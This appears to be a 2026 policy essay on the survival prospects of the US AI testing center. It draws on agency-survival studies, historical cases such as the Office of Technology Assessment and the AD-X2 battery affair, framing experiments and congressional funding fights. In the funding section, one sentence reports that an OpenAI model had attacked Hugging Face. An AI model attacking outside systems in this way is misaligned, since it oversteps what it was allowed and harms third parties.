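Legal form has the strongest evidence of the four rival explanations, at least for agencies, but the estimates may exaggerate its effect. A program that can win a vote in Congress probably already had more supporters, who might have protected it under any legal form. Statutory agencies clearly last longer, but the number of closures that a statute would prevent is uncertain.

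Good evidence also links a measure's survival to the president behind it, since both agencies and executive orders are more likely to be ended under a successor from the other party. These studies mostly measure party or ideology, so they cannot show whether a president objects to a policy itself or to the president who introduced it.

There is less evidence on organized beneficiaries. Lewis expected large agencies to last longer because they affect more people, but his main measure of size, whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget, made no clear difference. A budget line is also a crude proxy for organized support. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a mathematical model in which a sympathetic president's order can strengthen a weak interest group, which softens opposition and helps the policy outlast that president. The model shows how this could happen but doesn't estimate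 how often it does.

The researchers recorded subject, length, press coverage, legal authority and political conditions. None of these studies measures the burden that an order or agency places on companies, or its framing, meaning whether officials presented it as protection from danger or as useful capacity. The results therefore neither support nor refute the claim that neutral wording helps. Wording could also be part of the effect of party. If a new president's staff choose which orders to revoke by looking for titles that sound like the other party's, the data will show more revocations after a change of party but will not show that the titles were the reason.

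Researchers could test this with existing methods. Lowande and Poznansky sorted 63 percent of their orders by searching for phrases in the titles, and classified the rest without seeing the dates or the presidents' names. In a trial on 200 orders, they agreed 88.5 percent of the time. Coders could similarly label titles and opening paragraphs as risk-framed, neutral or mixed before learning what happened to the orders. They would also need to record each order's burden, since otherwise they could mistake the effect of compulsory duties for the effect of alarming language. The field is so small that this basic work has not been done. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* relays a call for research on how the drafting of an order affects its durability, and her own earlier article was one of the few on how long orders last.

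### A reporting duty and a testing office

Biden's order was easy to undo in Lowande and Poznansky's sense, because ending the reporting duty only meant giving up future reports, not recovering property or reversing construction. The order cited a 1950 law rather than a recent statute. But Biden signed it while Republicans controlled the House, which should have helped it last, according to Thrower's findings.

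A model without control variables in the Lowande and Poznansky supplement implies that about 20 percent of easily reversible orders issued under divided government ended in the next term if the new president came from the other party and his own party controlled Congress. The figure was about 10 percent for orders whose results were hard to undo. Orders in the AI order's position therefore usually survived the next term, but the AI order was longer and more prominent than most, and *Between Two Fires* links both features to a higher risk. The order's burden or wording could also have added to the risk.

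The Department of Commerce created the testing center, so the estimate for departmental orders is the closest match, though an imperfect one because Lewis left out offices too small for the government's manual, and the center might have been one of them. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, a change from a friendly president with a divided government to an unfriendly one with a unified government multiplies an agency's hazard of termination by about 2.7. A Republican president roughly doubles it again. Large deficits lower the hazard, but recent deficits are far larger than any in the data, so the model is a poor guide to the size of their effect.

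Even so, the center's formal survival needs no special explanation. An office with a 10 percent chance of being terminated each year, well above the historical average, would still have about an 81 percent chance of lasting two years and a 66 percent chance of lasting a four-year term. The center's supporters in the new government or its new name may have saved it, but many offices would have survived that long without either.

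By December 2026 the center was three years old, within the period when agencies have historically been most likely to close. In the same model, an agency created by statute is about half as likely to close in a given year as one created by a department. If the statute itself accounts for even part of that difference, codifying the center would help protect it, which no one has yet shown that renaming it can do.

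## Neutral technical bodies that were closed, attacked or kept

Agencies that have a statute fare better on average, but the averages don't show how a statute protects an office or when it fails to. Four histories help show this. In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which was neutral, bipartisan and had a statute, but kept the equally neutral Congressional Budget Office. In 1953 the Commerce Secretary forced out the head of the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, over a test result, then had to take him back. In 2025 Britain removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute, which has remained much stronger than the American center.

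### A statute without money

A Democratic Congress and a Republican president created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it, and the chair alternated between the two houses. The law required its staff to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, and they set out options without recommending any. Despite this neutral design, some champions of free enterprise joked that technology assessment meant "technology arrestment".

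The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) shows that the office's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995 (about $33 million in 2019 prices). Congress capped its staff employees at 143, though broader counts were around 200. Over 23 years, the office produced about 750 reports, background papers and other studies.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut the legislative branch's staff. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, attributes the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to that pledge. The office closed on 29 September 1995, according to its own publication *The OTA Legacy*.

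The main argument for closing the Office of Technology Assessment was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill, told the House that the Congressional Research Service and GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, could do the same work. He didn't criticize the quality of the office's work and called its staff "good, solid professionals". Other critics thought the office was too slow. A full study generally took 18 months to two years, and a Congress lasts only two years, so members had often voted before the report arrived.

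Critics also accused the office of bias, mostly because of its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that the office's quality controls seemed as careful as those of its sister agencies, but accused one division of trying to discredit Reagan's plan. The director had asked three outside analysts to review the division's study of missile defense. They praised it, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defense. The accusation of bias seems to have mattered more after the office closed. Duplication was central to the 1995 debate, but according to a 2004 article in the journal *The New Atlantis*, the belief in bias was the most significant reason Republicans opposed reviving the office.

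Two Republicans in the new majority, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, supported moving a smaller version of the office into the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm the research service, and the transfer never became law.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office's board, powers and duties remained in the U.S. Code after its last employee had left. Congress funds such offices one year at a time, so opponents could close it by ending its funding, without winning a vote to abolish it. A statute would protect the testing center from a president or Commerce Secretary who wanted to close it, but not from a Congress that withheld its money. Transformer reports that in the summer of 2026 a House committee was considering a bill that would write the center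 into law and raise its funding to $20 million, though later Congresses would still have to provide the money.

Attempts to revive the Office of Technology Assessment show how hard it is to reopen a closed office. A 2001 bill to restore it had 87 cosponsors but did not pass. Between 2011 and 2018 the House rejected five amendments to restart it, one of them by 223 votes to 179. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for it, but the final law left the money out. That September a Democratic representative and a Republican senator proposed nearly identical bills to bring it back as the "Congressional Office of Technology", without the word "assessment", and neither passed. When the National Academy of Public Administration studied Congress's need for scientific advice that year, its panel did not evaluate a revival because, one member explained, Congress had chosen for 25 years not to attempt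 one.

GAO later took on part of the work. It published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had completed 16 by April 2020. In 2019 it opened a science office that it planned to expand from 49 analysts to as many as 140. Congress therefore waited seven years for a partial substitute, and more than twenty for plans to build one close to the old scale. This delay supports the case for keeping even a diminished testing office open.

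The Office of Technology Assessment differed from the testing center in other ways that weaken the comparison. It belonged to Congress, so a hostile president could not have dismissed its director, and it closed under Bill Clinton. It wrote long studies of whole technologies and did not depend on companies to lend it unreleased products.

### Why the budget office was harder to close

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, two years after the Office of Technology Assessment and for a similar reason. Members of Congress did not want to depend on Richard Nixon's officials for expert advice. Like the technology office, the budget office was nonpartisan, established by statute and roughly the same size, and it made no policy recommendations. Closing it would have helped Republicans keep their promise to cut legislative staff just as well, so neither neutral presentation nor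 legal form explains why they closed only the technology office.

The two offices had different duties. Committees could ask for, wait for or ignore a technology assessment, and the 1972 act described the results as "one factor" in Congress's decisions. The law requires the budget office to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee sends to the full House or Senate. Members use those estimates to enforce spending limits and to attack each other's plans. Without them, congressional leaders would have had to rely on the president's figures.

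The new majority needed such figures for its own program. In March 1995 Congress told the budget office to also estimate what new federal mandates would cost states, local governments and businesses. Republicans had closed the other neutral adviser, but they used the budget office against Clinton, a Democrat. In November their leaders got him to accept the goal of a balanced budget by 2002, as measured by the budget office.

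This fits the third premise of the argument for neutral measures, that a measure survives if people in the other party want it for their own purposes. It gives less support to the idea that neutral wording wins those people over, because the technology office also used neutral wording. Punctuality may have mattered as much as the legal requirement, because the budget office finished its work in time for legislation and the technology office did not.

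In AI policy, the NSA's role is now more like the budget office's than the testing center's is, because Trump's June 2026 scheme cannot run without the NSA, while officials may ignore the center's findings. Congress could make the center harder to do without, for example by requiring one of its test results before a federal agency buys a frontier model. But that would give companies a reason to fight over the results, because a bad test can lose them sales, whereas a bad cost estimate can embarrass a bill's sponsor.

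### The battery additive and the Bureau of Standards

NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, learned this from the case of AD-X2, a white powder that California businessman Jess Ritchie sold as a way to revive worn-out car batteries. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, is the fullest account used here. It is the agency's own version of events, though it is frank about the bureau's losses.

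In 1952 the bureau spent about $25,000, a twentieth of 1 percent of its budget, on testing products for regulators. Its chemists found that AD-X2 was essentially a mixture of two common salts, sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate, and did nothing useful for a battery. The bureau's director, Allen Astin, arranged a blind test that year, using a modified version of Ritchie's procedure. A randomly chosen half of the batteries received the powder, and only Astin knew which. A panel that included Ritchie's people examined the plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Ritchie rejected the result because of a disagreement about when to add water.

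The bureau tried to stay neutral by neither endorsing nor condemning any brand, so it published its findings about battery additives in general. That policy gave Ritchie his best argument, which was that his product was different and deserved an exception. He organized his distributors to complain to Congress, and 28 senators wrote to the bureau in the second half of 1951.

The presidency changed parties in January 1953. Dwight Eisenhower's Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, was a former president of the National Association of Manufacturers who had promised a better climate for business. On 4 March his assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, ordered the bureau to stop giving the public any information about battery additives. Three weeks later he asked for Astin's resignation. No bureau director had been asked to resign before, even after a change of party. Weeks told a Senate committee that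 the bureau was not objective enough because its staff "discount entirely the play of the market place".

Three kinds of pressure made Weeks retreat. The first came from scientists outside the government. In *Acid Test*, a history of the affair, Martin credits censures by dozens of scientific organizations with forcing him to back down. Newspapers across the country joined in.

The bureau's staff also had leverage. As many as 400 threatened to leave over the car battery dispute, and many had offers from industry. Some of them designed guided missiles and fuzes, and the official in charge of that work warned that losing them would be "a major catastrophe".

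Finally, the bureau had a Visiting Committee of distinguished outsiders, which was required by statute to review the bureau's work every year and report to the Secretary. One member, Detlev Bronk, was also president of the National Academy of Sciences. Weeks wanted the Academy to appoint a panel to judge the battery tests. Bronk refused unless Astin stayed on for the time being, and Weeks gave way on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect. Weeks later asked the committee to suggest candidates for director, and its members unanimously urged him to keep Astin. Weeks reinstated Astin in August.

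Martin's emphasis on protest and NIST's account of Bronk's refusal are compatible. The protest made the dismissal politically damaging, and Bronk controlled a verdict that Weeks needed from the country's leading scientific body. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the Academy's panel called the bureau's tests "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit". A longer trial supported that verdict. Bureau staff had put the powder into three of six battery cells in their own power supply, and after ten and a half years the treated cells had 3.5 percent of the capacity of the untreated ones.

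The bureau got its director back and came out of the affair stronger, but it lost some of its work. Partly because of the affair, the government moved about 2,000 weapons staff to military laboratories, on the advice of a committee that Weeks had appointed to examine the bureau. As far as NIST can determine, nobody ever lifted the ban on distributing the battery publications. The bureau eventually gave up testing commercial products, the task that had caused the trouble. Ritchie stayed in business because the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint against him in 1956 after hearing from satisfied customers.

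At the hearings, Senator Homer Ferguson asked whether the bureau had in effect become a regulator, because other agencies could punish a company based on the bureau's tests. Astin answered that it was "a fact finding organization". Both men had a point, and both points apply to tests on frontier models. Even if the testers only measure, once officials can use the results to stop a sale, the people who lose money will treat the testers as regulators.

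Like the bureau, the center published technical findings under a Commerce Secretary who could stop them. But it has fewer defenses than the bureau had in 1953, when the bureau was more than fifty years old and had a large staff whose work the armed forces needed. The center had defenders in both parties and at OpenAI in 2026, but neither Collin Burns nor Chris Fall got his job back. Ritchie, who opposed Astin, was one small manufacturer with a grievance over a bad result, whereas the officials who restricted the center could offer a security reason.

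### Britain's institute after it lost the word "safety"

Britain's Conservative government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept the institute and its name when it came to power in July 2024, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or free speech. Lutnick chose similar priorities four months later.

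The British institute kept the word "safety" in its name when Labour took power, then lost it later under the same government. This is some evidence against the view that risk-framed bodies are endangered mainly by a change of party, but it is weak because Labour had not campaigned against the institute. The new name is also not neutral, since "security" too refers to protection from danger.

Transformer compared the two bodies in the summer of 2026, and the table adds the center's later record.

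| | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Almost six times the center's | About $15 million in 2026: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan |
| Staff | More than three times the center's | Small, but with some of Washington's strongest technical talent |
| Public findings on new American models | Several vulnerabilities, listed in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents | None in those documents; its own published assessments in July covered Chinese models |
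| Influence | Contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre | Little effect on the decisions of June 2026 |

Press accounts of the funding gap differ mostly because Transformer counts the loan. The Associated Press put the center's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain, while Transformer's ratio implies a little under $90 million. Together, the ratios for money and staff suggest that the British institute has nearly twice as much to spend per employee as the center, which matters because computing is expensive and companies compete for the same people.

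The US and British governments dropped "safety" from their AI institutes' names within four months of each other, so the names cannot explain the difference between the two bodies. Legal powers cannot explain it either, because neither body can regulate companies and Parliament has not given the British institute its own statute. The British institute's influence comes from money and from people with access to ministers. A hostile government could withdraw both, but the institute has not yet faced one.

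The British record on openness is also less impressive than it looks. The institute mostly examines models from American companies, so an unfavorable result seldom hurts a British company, just as the American center's reports on Chinese models seldom hurt an American one. Publishing a damaging report about a company that British ministers regarded as a national asset would be a harder test. Developers also write the documents in which many of the British findings appear, so they have some control over what the public sees.

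### Three survivors out of four is not a survival rate

The table below sets out the features that might have protected each body.

| | Neutral presentation | Own statute | Did others need its work? | Outside defenders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Yes | Yes | Useful but optional | Some, in both parties | Closed in 1995 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the budget process | Little needed in 1995 | Kept |
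| National Bureau of Standards | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially the armed forces | Many, and well organized | Kept, with its director; product tests later ended |
| British institute | No | No | Partly | Little needed so far | Kept under a new name |

The Office of Technology Assessment was a neutral body with a statute and a bipartisan board, yet it did not survive a change of majority. A body with "safety" in its name can survive a change of party, as one did in Britain. These cases show what is possible, whether or not they are typical.

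These four cases can't be used to estimate how often neutral bodies survive, even though three of the four stayed open. One of them was not neutral, and the attack on the Bureau of Standards was aimed at its director and publications, not its existence. More importantly, the cases were chosen because they make useful contrasts, and someone else could pick four bodies that all closed. Historians also write mostly about institutions in trouble, so neutral offices that carried on under a new government are likely to be underrepresented in histories.

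Choosing the cases at random would remove that bias, but four would still be far too few. If three of four randomly chosen bodies survived, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). Estimating a rate requires a nearly complete list, like the one the agency studies used.

The table has a similar weakness as an explanation. Other people's need for a body's work fits the outcomes better than neutrality or a statute does, but with four bodies and four features, some feature was likely to fit. It is also easy to call an office indispensable after it has survived. A fairer test would be to list in advance the agencies whose work is legally required for particular decisions, and then see whether those agencies last longer.

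## Whether neutral wording wins support in both parties

A neutral description can protect a program only if it changes who supports it. Psychologists have tested how much labels and party endorsements affect support for carbon charges and welfare. In Congress, members of both parties have voted to authorize the testing center in law but have been slower to fund it.

### One charge with two labels

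In 2010 the psychologists David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber published three online experiments on a charge for carbon emissions. Participants chose between identical products, one of which cost more because its price included the charge. For example, a flight from New York to Los Angeles cost $345 without the charge and $352 with it. Some participants read that the charge was a carbon tax, and others read that it was a carbon offset. The table shows how many chose the more expensive product in the first two experiments.

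| | First experiment (245 people): offset | First: tax | Second experiment (337 people): offset | Second: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 50% | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 49% | 28% | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 53% | 13% | 58% | 26% |

The first experiment included only about 60 Republicans, roughly 30 for each label, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The two groups also read slightly different explanations of the charge's purpose. In the second experiment only the label differed, and Republicans were still 32 percentage points less willing to pay a "tax".

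The researchers argue that people first look for reasons to choose the option whose label sounds more attractive, and then find fewer reasons for the other option. To check this, they told participants in the third experiment which ticket to think about first. BPS Research Digest's *How framing affects our thought processes* (2010) reports that 54 percent of Republicans did not follow the instruction, but that the label no longer made those who did follow it avoid the charge. That fits the explanation, although the Republicans who complied may have disliked the word "tax" less to begin with.

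These results support the premise that presentation affects who backs a measure, but they probably overstate how much a new name can help a government program. Participants in the first experiment also said whether the charge should be compulsory. Among Independents and Republicans, the label moved those answers by about 0.4 standard deviations, much less than its effects of 1.3 and 2.0, respectively, on their own purchases.

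The label also worked because many Republicans already disliked taxes. Renaming an AI program would have a similar effect only if the old name contained a word that one party disliked as much. Participants saw only one label, whereas members of Congress know the center used to be Biden's AI Safety Institute.

### What happens when a party takes a side

A party's endorsement can matter more than a policy's content. *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) describes four experiments on students with strong political views. In the first, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives read a made-up newspaper report about a welfare plan. One version of the plan offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, housing subsidies and college tuition. The other offered $250 a month for at most 18 months and none of those extras. Some students read that 95 percent of House Democrats and only 10 percent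 of House Republicans supported the plan, while the rest read the reverse.

On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor), liberals gave the plan an average of 5.46 if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 without. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's support.

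The students judged the plans by their content when they did not know where the parties stood. In the second experiment, liberals without that information preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31. Liberals who were told that Democrats supported the harsh plan, or that Republicans supported the generous one, preferred the harsh plan, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party just as closely. They also thought the details of the plan had influenced them far more than their party had.

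Cohen chose committed partisans and gave them an unusually clear signal, so the effect is likely to be weaker in the general public. In a 2009 study of 4,019 American adults, the political scientist Adam Berinsky varied what people read about a possible military intervention in South Korea. Support rose by 12 to 22 percent when both parties backed the intervention instead of opposing it. Changing the stated reasons and expected casualties had a smaller effect, moving support by 5 to 12 percent. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy, but that encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference.

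If endorsement matters this much, the tasks Trump gave the center in his AI Action Plan should have raised its standing among Republicans more than the removal of "safety" from its name. The two changes came seven weeks apart, so it is impossible to tell from the center's history which had more effect. Lutnick also endorsed the center when he announced the new name, because he signaled to Republicans that the office was now theirs.

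Cohen also found, unexpectedly, that students rated a plan more highly when it ran against its supporters' usual politics, such as a generous welfare plan backed by Republicans. The effect was clear for Republican sponsors but only marginal for Democratic ones. This suggests that recruiting a sponsor who usually opposes regulation may help a measure more than giving it a bland name.

An experiment could separate the effect of an office's name from the effect of who endorses it. Each respondent would read about the same testing office, described as a "safety", "security" or "standards" center and as backed by Biden, Trump or nobody named. To reliably detect a difference between 50 and 60 percent Republican support for any two of the nine descriptions, researchers would need about 390 Republicans for each, or roughly 3,500 in all. The results would measure public opinion, which may differ from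 the views of the few, far better informed advisers who reviewed Biden's AI measures in 2025.

### What the 2026 exit poll measured

AI was a prominent issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

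This figure does not show support for government testing. The question combined AI with data centers. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state ballot measures restricting data centers, so many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, water or noise when they answered. Voters who wanted stricter rules and voters who wanted fewer rules could both have called the issue crucial.

Polls about testing itself would still need careful reading, because people give up nothing by agreeing that the government should test powerful AI models before release. Pollsters could better measure the strength of support by asking whether the testing is worth spending $100 million, or worth delaying a popular product for 30 days. They would also need to report Republicans' and Democrats' answers separately, because a party can be divided even when a large overall majority agrees.

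### Agreement in committee

Congress has considered several bills to write the center into law. The longest-running is the Future of AI Innovation Act, whose sponsors are two Democratic senators, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, but it did not become law. The senators reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026.

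The bill shows how a bridging measure can attract support. According to MeriTalk, it would require safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological and cyber threats, create prize competitions, and order a review of federal regulations that may hinder AI innovation. Cantwell argued for it by citing American leadership and competitiveness, while Young wanted AI development to reflect "American values". FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* lists both a software industry association and groups concerned with AI safety among the bill's supporters. But the coalition may have formed more because of the bill's contents than its wording, since the sponsors included something for each group.

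The 2024 vote also gives some reason to doubt that a neutral name won over Republicans, because the office was still called the AI Safety Institute at the time. But it is weak evidence either way because it was a voice vote, in which members call out yes or no together and nobody records how each of them voted.

The House has gone about as far. On 25 June 2026 its Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the center into law. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). "Security" would replace "standards", the most neutral word in the name Lutnick had chosen.

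The same committee voted 29 to 0 to codify the National AI Research Resource, the shared computing program. Obernolte argued that without it, rising computing costs might confine advanced research to large companies. His earlier bill for the same purpose, the CREATE AI Act, had been in committee since March 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Members apparently did not consider the program urgent.

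One of the day's few disputes concerned a bill directing NIST to improve how it measures data centers' energy and water use. Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, voted against it. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend it so that NIST would also study the effects on nearby communities. She said the majority had threatened to withdraw the bill if she offered her amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would consider every amendment. The results could strengthen local opposition to data centers, even though measuring electricity and water sounds more neutral than testing models for dangerous abilities.

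Openly risk-framed proposals also attracted members of both parties in 2026. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Crowell & Moring counts 11 cosponsors from both parties. The bill would require developers of the largest models to report incidents and undergo independent audits, and would let the Commerce Secretary halt work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". In November, two Democrats and a Republican founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members had joined by the end of the month.

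These examples show that a program's drafters cannot assume the other party will still dislike the same words two years later. They do not show that the word "safety" was harmless in early 2025, because models had since become much better at hacking, and more Republicans may have become willing to use the word.

Unanimous committee approval is also easy to win, because members give up little by approving a small office and can expect most such bills to go no further. A vote of the full House or Senate uses scarce time and may require members to give up something else. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote put senators of both parties on record against large companies in a dispute over who may regulate AI, which is not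 a neutral subject.

### From $10 million to $100 million

Funding is a better test of commitment than a committee vote. Congress sets up a program and caps its funding in an authorization, but it provides the money in a separate appropriation.

| Amount for the center | Period | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Appropriated |
| $20 million a year | Fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | Authorization in the House bill approved by committee |
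| $100 million a year | Proposed change to the same bill | Obernolte withdrew the amendment |
| $100 million a year | Fiscal years 2027 to 2029 | Authorization in the draft Great American AI Act |

The center had also received $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its regular funding therefore stayed the same through the change of president, the new name and the growth in models' hacking ability, which is drift in the sense used by Hacker, Pierson and Thelen. The office did not get more regular money under either the alarming name or the neutral one.

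Obernolte called $20 million a year "insufficient" for everything his bill would require. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. Babin supported an increase but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported $100 million.

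Transformer gives a more procedural explanation. Its two sources said that a House rule barred the bill from authorizing more than the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling, and that amendments to exceed it were never formally introduced. Roll Call, however, reports that Obernolte did offer his amendment. According to both outlets, the committee never voted on the larger sum, so it is unclear how many members would have supported it.

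At $20 million a year, the center would have about a quarter of the British institute's budget. At $100 million, it would have somewhat more than the British institute, though it would also have many more large developers to deal with.

In July Obernolte raised the subject again at a hearing with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who agreed that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". Kratsios explained that it has to recruit experts who could earn far more at private companies. Although the center has a neutral name, Obernolte pointed to a danger when he argued that it urgently needed more money. He cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that its own AI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

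Support looked weaker in the annual spending bills than in the committee votes. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved its commerce, justice and science bill 32 to 28. Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) reports that the bill would cut science agencies, a group that includes NIST, by 31 percent. The center itself would not necessarily lose 31 percent, because Congress can cut an agency and still protect one of its programs. But one committee can approve a larger authorization while another shrinks the budget that would fund it.

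The Senate's equivalent bill was still a committee draft on 12 November, the date printed on the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026). The draft would provide $81.1 billion in total, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Even $100 million for the center would be about an eighth of 1 percent of that, so the sum is affordable. But the center has to compete for it with NASA, the FBI and other agencies that have many more defenders.

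### The end of one Congress and the start of another

The Great American AI Act bundled a popular proposal with an unpopular one. Obernolte and Trahan released the draft two days after Trump signed his June order on testing. The nearly 270-page draft would codify the center, require large developers to report serious safety incidents, and set up facilities for testing AI systems. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, it would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. Most Democrats found that restriction too broad, and according to Transformer it all but ended the draft's chances. The sponsors then tried to pass parts of the draft separately, including the center's codification.

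The dispute over state laws continued with the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Trahan and Obernolte, who had done the most to build a bipartisan coalition, could still agree about the center but not about the wider deal it was part of.

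By then the election had changed the bills' prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will expire. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and a unanimous committee vote from June 2026 will carry no legal weight.

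*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress began. The bill would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, which matches the sum and dates in the Great American AI Act. The article is a second-hand account of what Obernolte wanted and does not show that he had the votes.

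The annual defense authorization bill was another possible route. Congress passes one almost every year, so members use it to carry other measures, such as the ten-year extension of a law on sharing information about cyberattacks that the House attached. But on 14 July 2026 the Senate fell short, 50 to 46, of the 60 votes it needed to begin debate on its own version, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to Trump's military actions involving Iran.

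Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the future of both the defense bill and military spending as uncertain after the election. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the two together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. In November, the push to add AI provisions to the defense bill centered on exports of advanced chips to China, and House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. A scandal involving the head of Nvidia had made chips urgent, while nothing comparable had drawn members' attention to the testing center.

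Congress had not agreed on overall spending for fiscal year 2027 either. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that a shutdown deadline was approaching and that the White House had sent Congress its requests for another stopgap bill. Such bills usually continue the previous year's funding, so the center would get about $10 million a year unless Congress made an exception.

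Trump remains president after the election, so it does not add a second change of administration. It may still test support for the center, because Democrats will control the committees that oversee it while it does work for Trump. They could fund it because they want stronger testing, or withhold funding because they distrust the officials who control its results. A new law will normally need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

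### What a statute would leave to the Secretary

Obernolte wants to codify the center to give it continuity. He told the House committee early in 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to start its own agency, and that the center needed a long-term mission. A statute would help because no president or Commerce Secretary could then abolish the center on their own.

The center's independence is harder to write into law. In 2026 officials replaced its director and told it to stop publishing assessments, without having to close it. A law that established the center and listed its tasks could still leave the Secretary free to do both. According to Transformer, the House bill would mostly let the center continue its current work with more stability and slightly more money. The bill would not create a general duty for developers or federal agencies to follow the center's findings.

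Protecting the center's judgment would take more specific provisions. Congress could give the director a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissal. It could also set a deadline for the center to publish a summary of each evaluation, and require any official who blocked publication to give Congress a written reason. Classified details could go to the intelligence committees. These provisions would make interference easier for outsiders to see, though a Secretary could still choose a compliant director or ask for fewer tests.

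Another option is to move the center out of NIST. The House bill calls for a study of this, and some members have discussed other departments, including Energy, State and the Pentagon. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience with national security work. It would also have less of a conflict between testing products and promoting the companies that sell them, which the Commerce Department faces because its mission is economic growth. But a move alone would only change which cabinet secretary could overrule the testers, since every secretary serves at the president's pleasure.

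Writing the center into law could narrow its work. When Kratsios endorsed the idea early in 2026, he wanted the center to focus on standards, which he considered NIST's strength. By July he was also asking for resources to test and evaluate models. Members of Congress who want early warning of dangerous models and members who want help for American exporters can both vote for a permanent center, but they would give it different duties. A bill vague enough to satisfy both groups would be easy to use for other purposes.
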